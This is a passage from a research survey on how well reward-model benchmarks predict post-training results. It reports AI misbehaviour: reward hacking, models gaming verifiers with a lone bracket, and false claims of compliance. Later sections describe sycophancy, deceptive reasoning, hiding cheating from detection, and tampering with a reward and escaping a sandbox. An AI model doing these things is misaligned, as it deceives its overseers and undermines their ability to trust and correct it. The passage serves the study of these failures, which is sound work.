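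Other methods adapt the reward model without collecting new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adjusts a reward model to the newest policy's responses throughout PPO and reports faster training and a higher true reward. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at every step using a group of responses from the current policy. These methods can make a reward model more consistent on unfamiliar responses. But if the model confidently gives too high a score to a new kind of answer, the unlabelled responses contain no human judgement to correct the error.

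### Blind spots that the gold model shares

Like an AI judge, a gold model can't reveal a bias it shares with the proxy. If both overrate answers that sound confident, a policy that learns to bluff will raise both scores. The experiment will record an improvement, and the gold score will underestimate the harm from the shared error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated and that their results might therefore not carry over to real training. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and Wen and colleagues started all ten reward models from the same network.

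Using different model families should help. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold model with proxies from the Qwen family. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so they may share some preferences.

The gold model was also trained on human judgements of a particular distribution of responses, and an optimised policy can move away from that distribution just as it moves away from the proxy's training data. This causes no error within the experiment, which defines the gold score as the true reward. However, the gold score is likely to predict human judgements least reliably for heavily optimised responses, which are the ones the experiment is meant to assess.

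Human labels are also noisier than those in most of these experiments. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, a third of them differed from the noise-free ones. The gold score still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way, but the fit was slightly looser. People also sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between labels and intentions the main limitation of their work, because a gold model leaves it out.

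They also did not expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warn that the formulas may break down once policies can do so. The later studies have not tested whether the formulas do break down in a model close to the leading ones, since none of the policies in these experiments had more than about 9 billion parameters.

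## Reward-model benchmarks compared with the results of post-training

Few developers have the compute to train a policy on every reward model they consider, so most begin with a public benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed test distribution. It consists of prompts, two or more responses to each from a pool of models, and labels for which response is better. The score is usually the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the better response first. *RewardBench* (2024), the first toolkit of this kind, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. The pool of models seldom includes the policy a developer wants to train and can't include the policy that training will produce.

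RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, is attractive because it takes about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model and needs no new labels. A benchmark's usefulness to a developer depends on how well its score predicts the result of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Wen and colleagues found only a loose relation between the two when a gold model judged the results. Two larger projects checked the relation using public votes and standard tests of ability.

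### Public votes on nine trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built from two sets of data.

The human-preference set contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Twenty models wrote the responses and 6,120 people voted. PPE computes seven metrics on this set, including pairwise accuracy, how closely the reward model's ranking of the twenty models matches the public's, and whether the reward model is overconfident.

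The correctness set has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses, all from one of four models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini). A program checks whether each response is correct, so the labels don't depend on taste. The remaining five metrics include accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Others come from a curve that shows how often the response the reward model scores highest among K is correct, as K grows from 1 to 32. On the coding prompts, many of these curves rose and then fell.

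Frick and colleagues argue that choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses (best-of-32) moves the distribution about as far as PPO does. The KL divergence of best-of-32 is about 2.5. But at the same KL divergence, PPO can make a response more than 32 times as likely, which best-of-32 can't do, so the curves may miss faults in rare responses.

To find out which metrics matter, they picked nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model then built its own training set by pairing its favourite response to each prompt with one drawn from a random place in its ranking, and DPO trained a policy on those pairs. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three untouched models. The group's online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, gives the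 metrics on hard prompts:

| Reward model | Accuracy, hard prompts | Agreement with public ranking of 20 models, hard prompts | Accuracy, correctness set | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
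| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means that users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the bottom four policies, which were trained with highly rated reward models, are indistinguishable from the starting policy.

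Accuracy on the human-preference set was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Agreement with the public's ranking of the twenty models had almost no predictive value, because errors on individual responses average out over thousands of comparisons, whereas training uses individual pairs. Skywork-Gemma-27B, for example, ranks the models nearly as the public does but gets only 57% of hard pairs right.

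RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is limited evidence against RewardBench, because the experiment included only reward models that did well on it and so left out the poor ones it might have identified.

The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only nine policies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even without adjusting for the number of metrics and categories that Frick and colleagues tried. Removing the two Athene models lowers the correlation between accuracy on hard prompts and Arena score from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the paper's nine authors also worked on Athene.

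The experiment also favours the human-preference set, because that set's prompts, most of the training prompts and the final votes come from Chatbot Arena. Any bias among Arena users therefore counts as quality at every stage. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably just prefers the longer answer, gets 59.8% of the hard pairs right, which is better than three of the nine reward models do, but only 46% of the correctness pairs. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human-preference metrics fell slightly and those with the correctness metrics did not change.

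The reward models scored only the starting policy's responses. DPO used those rankings, and nothing the policy wrote later was scored, so the policy could not search for responses that a reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO carries more risk of overoptimisation and may need a reward model with different qualities.

### RewardBench 2 and seventeen PPO runs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished queries from real users. It covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The responses come from 20 models, except for a few written by people.

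Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-16. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on example answers, generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models was used to select the highest-scoring response. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. This correlation is strong, but it depends on a fairly weak generator. When they tried stronger generators, too many of the 16 responses were correct for the selection to reveal much about the reward model.

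They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on these tests. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tests, so its numbers can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model; training data include the source of the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
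| The same, with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model; trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 runs, the benchmark score and the PPO result have a correlation of 0.72. Among the 14 reward models that Malik and colleagues did not deliberately spoil, that correlation is −0.72, while the benchmark score's correlation with the best-of-16 result is 0.65. The benchmark can therefore help developers identify a broken reward model or choose one for selecting responses. But a developer who used it to pick a reward model for PPO would have chosen the one whose policy gained 0.4 points, when nine others would have given gains of 5.4 to 6.6.

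Within the first group, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. The best policy of all came from the reward model with the second-lowest score in the group. One likely reason is that the starting policy had little more to gain, since training it with DPO on the same kind of preference data gives 60.3. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, across various training settings. If a policy improved for a while and then began to exploit its reward model, the table would show only the improvement.

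The version published at ICLR 2026, which the conference's website lists as *RewardEval*, keeps the main results and adds the 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench, both PPE sets and RM-Bench. All four rank the Llama-based reward models at or near the top, so consulting another benchmark would not have helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

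### Is the lineage effect a matter of distribution?

The difference in lineage is only a difference in post-training, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models all started as Llama 3.1 8B.

Several differences in training data could explain the drop for the two reward models trained on other prompts, although it looks like an ordinary distribution problem. These models were trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 comparisons. They were not trained on the Tulu collection, which has 270,000 comparisons, covers the prompts used in PPO, and includes responses from the starting policy. The experiment can't show which of these differences contributed most to the drop.

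The lineage effect is harder to explain in this way, because one comparison holds the data constant. Malik and colleagues trained one Llama-based and two Tulu-based reward models on the same Tulu comparisons, with the same learning rate and number of passes. PPO scored 56.4 with the Llama-based model and 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu-based ones. Yet when the models were used to select among the starting policy's own responses, the Llama-based one did best, with 54.7 against 53.6 and 53.0. So neither the training data nor poor ranking of the starting policy's responses explains the lower PPO score.

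If distribution is the cause, the problem must come from responses that the policy produces only after training begins. The reward models may extrapolate to these differently. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each kind of reward model ranked responses from its own base model's family higher than the other reward models did. A Tulu-based reward model may therefore slightly favor a Tulu policy's usual style, while a Llama-based one may push the policy toward a style unlike its own.

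Three other explanations have nothing to do with unfamiliar responses:

- The Llama-based reward models may give the policy's responses scores that lie close together, which slows PPO but doesn't affect best-of-16, as Razin and colleagues showed. A policy that had barely learned would end up near 54.1, and these did.
- Their scores may be on a different scale, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325 and the gap remained, but a large difference in scale would need a larger correction.
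- PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward, and many implementations start it from the reward model's weights. If this one did, the change of lineage affected two networks, not one.

The PPE results fit all of these accounts. Training with InternLM2-7B, a reward model from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy, while training with Skywork-Llama-8B, which shares a base model with the policy, produced no improvement. DPO uses only how a reward model ranks the starting policy's responses, so lineage should matter little.

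Researchers could separate the explanations by labeling a few hundred responses from the PPO-trained policies, then comparing how accurately the two kinds of reward model rank the responses and how widely each spreads its scores. So far, the evidence for a lineage effect comes from three reward models and one starting policy. Malik and colleagues also used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), so the PPO runs don't test pairings of families as distant as Qwen and Llama.

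### Adjusting the benchmark to the policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested more policies in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and also found that reward-model accuracy predicted post-training gains poorly. They trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on each of 13 reward models, with ArmoRM as the gold model. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4, and for some policies it was negative. They saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, and when a GPT model rather than ArmoRM judged the trained policies.

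Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy counts harmless mistakes. Policy-gradient training generally makes a response more likely only if its score is above the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 0.5, and a reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.3. The order is wrong, but training makes both less likely. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.9, the same mistake makes the bad response more likely. They define a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a wrong order as a mistake when all the bad responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the result of training better than plain accuracy, though its correlations were still below 0.4.

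They also weighted each benchmark example by how likely the starting policy was to write its responses, but this did not consistently help. This result is evidence against the idea that benchmarks predict poorly mainly because other models wrote the responses. The evidence isn't conclusive because weighting can only reuse responses already in the benchmark, and the weights come from the policy before training.

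One of their theorems shows that, for a fixed amount of training, the learned and true rewards lead to nearly the same policy if they differ only on responses that the starting policy almost never gives. The probability that counts as "almost never" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A fault in 1 response in 10,000 can therefore ruin a long training run even if it doesn't matter in a short one.

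Another approach predicts the trained policy itself. *PoEM* (2026) estimates the policy a new reward model would produce by combining policies already trained on other reward models. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, it used policies trained on five smaller models from that family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the estimate was closer to the real policy than the policy from a second training run on the same reward model was. Combined, the five smaller models' scores explained 87% of the variation in the larger model's scores among a reference model's responses to the same prompt, while those of nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. Agreement on ordinary responses can thus predict much of what a policy will learn, at least among closely related reward models. It doesn't show whether the policy will be any good, because related reward models can share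 a fault.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. It reports that, on three benchmarks, verdict accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of training, while a score that also counts the soundness of the rationale had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. Such high correlations deserve some suspicion until another group replicates them, particularly because *R-Align* also proposes a training method that targets rationale quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores predict best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists correlation with the trained policy's performance among the criteria for a good benchmark.

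### Step-by-step rewards, rubrics and agents

Process reward models score each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer. The usual benchmark for them, ProcessBench, tests whether they can find the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses both ProcessBench and best-of-n on mathematics problems, with responses from Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses six generators, up to 128 responses per problem, and a search that keeps the most promising partial solutions. These tests don't update the generator, as PPO does, and RewardBench 2 has shown that the same reward models can perform differently under best-of-n and PPO.

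*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained a policy, an agent that analyses data. With process rewards, the agent answered 78.7% of questions correctly on one test and 64.8% on another, more than with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result. With outcome rewards, the agent's behaviour became so uniform after 200 steps that the reward stopped rising. This supports process rewards, but the experiment used only one process reward model, so it can't show whether a model with a better benchmark score would have produced a better agent.

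Rubric-based training replaces the single preference score with a list of criteria for each question, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 3,000 fixed responses to science questions, half of them reference answers and half written by Qwen3-4B, with labels from GPT-4o. The most accurate judges were *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.835, compared with 0.609 for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. Training with the probe also produced a better policy, raising the rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when training with the larger judge.

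In this case, the judge that was more accurate on the fixed responses was also the better one for training, but one comparison between two judges can't show how closely accuracy and training results are related. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading proprietary model trained policies of similar quality.

An agent's response is a whole sequence of actions, and reward-model benchmarks mostly take these sequences from agents other than the one being trained. CUARewardBench contains recordings of seven agents using desktop software, with the key good and bad actions marked. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tests its process rewards on those recordings and separately uses them to train another agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares pairs of tool-using runs. It checks practical value by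 having each reward model pick one run from a shared set, which is best-of-n selection. *RLAnything* (2026) comes closer to the trained agent's own distribution by scoring reward models on 16 rollouts per task from the model that serves as the policy. However, a stronger model labels the individual steps, and it may make the same mistakes as the reward model.

### What the outcome measures leave out

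PPE measures a trained policy by votes, and RewardBench 2 measures it by its average score on tests of ability. Both measures can rise while a policy learns an unwanted behavior, just as the success rate rose for the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer. To find such a behavior, evaluators have to look for it specifically and count how often it occurs.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) examined the responses of policies trained with different rubric-based rewards. On the first test, the starting policy ended 10 of 541 responses with a summary or an assessment of its own work, and one of these claimed that the response met the user's requirements. After training on the Rubric-ARM reward, the policy ended 133 responses this way, and 56 of them claimed compliance. On a second test, it claimed compliance in 228 of 1,200 responses. It also failed 63% of the instructions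 about capitalisation, often because of text it had added around the answer. Ignoring the first and last lines and any bold or italic formatting raised its score on the first test by 12 points.

Other rewards for the same task did not have this effect. A policy trained on Rubric-RM produced one claim of compliance, and policies trained on the paper's own reward produced at most two each. The starting policy produced such a claim in only 1 of 541 responses, so a benchmark built from ordinary responses would probably contain too few examples to show that Rubric-ARM rewards them.

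## What developers observed in their own training runs

A benchmark contains only responses collected in advance, but a developer who trains a policy can also examine what it writes as it learns. Several AI companies have published accounts of what they found this way in real training runs, and some describe failures that nobody had thought to test for. Each account relies on a substitute for the true reward, such as a second reward model, an AI judge or employees who notice something odd.

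### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early assistant at Anthropic. They regard human comparisons of the policy at different points in training as the rigorous check on a reward model, but each check requires new labels. To avoid collecting more, they split their existing comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored the policies' responses with both.

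The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy scored it higher. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The KL penalty probably did little to limit the policy. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a divergence typically below 100, it reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and a score difference of 0.1 means that annotators pick the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time.

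This test uses the policy's own responses and needs no new labels, but the second reward model, like a gold model, can't reveal errors that it shares with the first. Suppose a policy gains 2 points by exploiting a bias in all the data, such as a preference for long answers, and 0.5 points by exploiting a quirk of the reward model it trains against. The two scores then differ by 0.5, a fifth of the total error. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Agreement between the scores is only weak evidence against exploitation, though a gap is good evidence of it.

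In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train a policy against one AI verifier and evaluate it with a panel of three leading models from different families, to depend less on any single judge. They distinguish exploitation of the verifier from gaps in the rubric. A panel can catch answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, but judges who apply the same rubric will miss anything important that it omits.

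### Fresh comparisons from the latest policy

Unusually high reward model scores can also be a warning sign. At an earlier stage of the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those of the responses in the comparison data, its helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples.

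The shortage arose because Anthropic's crowdworkers, when testing for harmful behaviour, picked the more harmful response at each turn, so later turns rarely showed what a good reply would look like. Comparing score ranges needs no labels, but a high score doesn't prove exploitation, because a policy that has really improved may also score higher than its training data.

Anthropic's main remedy was to update the data roughly every week. Crowdworkers talked to the best current policies, and Bai and colleagues added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained the reward model and the policy. They also deployed several snapshots at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

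The final reward model ordered 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came mostly from the original models, 70% when they were selected with an early reward model, and 67% when they came from the regularly updated policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being hard to tell apart. That is plausible, but a reward model that is less reliable on newer responses would produce the same figures. Measuring how often people agree with one another on each set would help separate the two explanations.

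A controlled experiment provides better evidence for the updates. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original models, and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They trained a policy using each reward model, with identical settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy from the mixed data. The two datasets were about the same size, so the improvement didn't come from having more comparisons. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and the mixture still included older responses, so it doesn't support discarding older data.

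Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about continued feedback in 2017, and Meta applied it to its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can "quickly degrade" without examples of the latest policy's responses. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on its latest model before each round of tuning, and more than a million comparisons overall. The models improved as the data accumulated, but the amount of data and the model it came from changed together, so this history can't show how much each contributed.

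### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

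Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.6. The total effect is −0.4, so training discourages flattery. If another change halves the weight of the primary reward, the total becomes +0.1 and training encourages flattery. Neither reward model has become less accurate, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the finished policy, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who receive it with those of other users. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user tests and released the update.

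The A/B tests sampled the right distribution, the optimised policy's responses to real users, but the measurements were flawed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its usual A/B metrics, so the tests partly reused the signal that had rewarded the behaviour. If users tend to approve of flattery, collecting more of these ratings will only make the wrong result more precise. The expert testers had a much smaller sample, but they could report any problem they noticed.

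The tests were also too short to show how people would respond over a longer period. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over poor behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

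### Verifiers that accept a single bracket

Mathematics seems to avoid the problem of subjective ratings because each question has a known answer. A *verifier* rewards the policy when its answer matches the known one. However, simple rules can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours", so some developers use a language model as the verifier.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based and model-based verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 responses labelled by GPT-4o. On responses from a strong reasoning model, the rule-based verifiers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but on the hardest dataset they recognised as few as 78% of the correct answers. They recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger policies, which solve more of the complex problems.

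They then built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. The table shows how four models performed on these answers. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the model accepts. The last two columns show how often each model accepted wrong answers that had a misleading introduction or were just a meaningless symbol.

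| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by introduction | Fooled by symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning the small DeepSeek model improved both its precision and its recall on the fixed set, so a developer relying on that set would have chosen the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues used each version in a hybrid verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. At every checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, generated answers and had GPT-4o check them. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations and diverged from GPT-4o's assessment, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit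 a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or long gibberish. The fixed set contained ordinary attempts at the problems, so it could hardly have revealed this weakness.

The best checkpoint of the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6 on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 for the hybrid with the original DeepSeek model and 55.0 for rules alone. The rules undervalue good answers, which led to a regret of about two points here. The fine-tuned verifier overvalued bad answers, and training eventually collapsed. The averages don't reflect that collapse because they use the best checkpoint from each run.

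The original DeepSeek model also accepted a meaningless symbol 23.6% of the time, but the policy never learned to exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. Another possible reason is that a trick has to earn more reward than trying to solve the problem. If the verifier accepts a bracket a quarter of the time, answering with a bracket earns more only on questions that the policy gets right less than a quarter of the time. In either case, the successful training run did not prove that the verifier was safe for a different policy.

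Deliberate attacks gave a better warning of trouble in training than precision did. The last two verifiers in the table have the same precision, but the misleading introductions fooled one about a hundred times as often as the other. xVerify gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, which Huang and colleagues think leaves less for an attacker to manipulate. When they trained a policy with it, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed below 0.004 throughout.

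### Auditing the rollouts

GPT-4o's checks in that experiment covered a random sample of training questions. AI companies also search their training rollouts for *reward hacking*, here meaning a high score obtained without doing the task as intended. In its November 2025 system card (a safety and performance report) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives the rates that an automated classifier found on a subset of the training data and on separate tests:

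| Model | Training data | Coding tasks prone to hacking | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10% | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 0% | 55% | 35% |

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 hacked at the same rate on training data, but Opus hacked nearly twice as many of the impossible tasks. A low hacking rate in training therefore doesn't mean a model will behave well when it can't complete a task honestly. The fall from 10% to 1% between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is hard to interpret, because a better-behaved model, better scoring programs or a different mix of tasks could each have caused it.

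Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. On about 1% of the science and mathematics training questions, the model's reasoning was unfaithful or deceptive. It typically settled on one answer and then submitted another for no clear reason. Anthropic thinks the model probably recognised the question and remembered the expected answer. A reward based only on the final answer would count this as success.

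Reviews on this scale can find faults far too rare for human labelling to catch. If a fault affects 1 response in 10,000, a sample of 300,000 transcripts contains about 30 cases. But a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts produces about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred is real, and the reviewers checking them can easily get used to dismissing them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing training environments (tasks combined with the programs that score them) faster than it could check them. In April 2026, it stopped changing the environments in use for about a month, reviewed them, and flagged more than 10% for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. It restored the flagged environments only after fixing them. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as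 false positives, which left faulty environments in training longer.

Two months earlier, a problem had led Anthropic to discard three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments.

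### Why ChatGPT mentioned goblins

OpenAI traced a more harmless habit to a particular reward. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in this personality as elsewhere.

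OpenAI then compared the scores of reinforcement learning responses to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for responses that mentioned them. This figure counts any positive difference, however small, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Luo and colleagues used a similar check on robot rollouts before training, but few developers would think to test for mentions of goblins in advance.

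The habit also spread beyond the prompts on which OpenAI applied the reward. As the model mentioned goblins more often with the Nerdy instructions, its mentions without them increased by nearly the same proportion. A test limited to the prompts on which a reward is active can therefore miss part of its effect. Training on the model's own earlier responses may have reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so the habit returned.

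### Behaviour that monitors miss

An audit that starts with the highest-scoring responses will find a policy that maximises its score openly, but may miss one that hides its cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a possible case from a capability evaluation. The model had obviously cheated to get a nearly perfect submission, but it handed in a less suspicious one, and its reasoning mentioned avoiding detection.

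*Section 4b*, another summary of the same system card, reports that Anthropic identified internal features associated with concepts such as reward hacking and deception. The company regularly sampled training transcripts, flagged those with feature activations in the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour. This method can catch behaviour that the text doesn't reveal, provided the features represent those concepts. A percentile threshold flags some transcripts however well the model behaves, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model hacks its reward.

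Another difficulty is that a policy may learn what its grader favours and act accordingly whenever it expects to be graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, favoured the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copy trained on the first set uses the style 70% of the time and the other copy uses it 30% of the time, the gap between them is 40 percentage points.

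This gap tended to grow during training, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues also found that a late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early checkpoint's did. If a policy adapts to its grader in this way, its training rollouts are weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading it.

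If developers penalise every behaviour that a monitor flags, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit it too. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions and keep hacking. Anthropic says it modified a new classifier for its training environments to avoid this incentive.

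### Few comparison runs, and selective publication

When a company finds a faulty reward, it usually fixes the fault and continues training, so there is seldom a second run to show what the fault would have caused. Anthropic made a partial comparison by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that past models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that faulty rewards can cause much broader misbehaviour, but training only on hackable environments is far more extreme than training on a mixture in which about a tenth are faulty.

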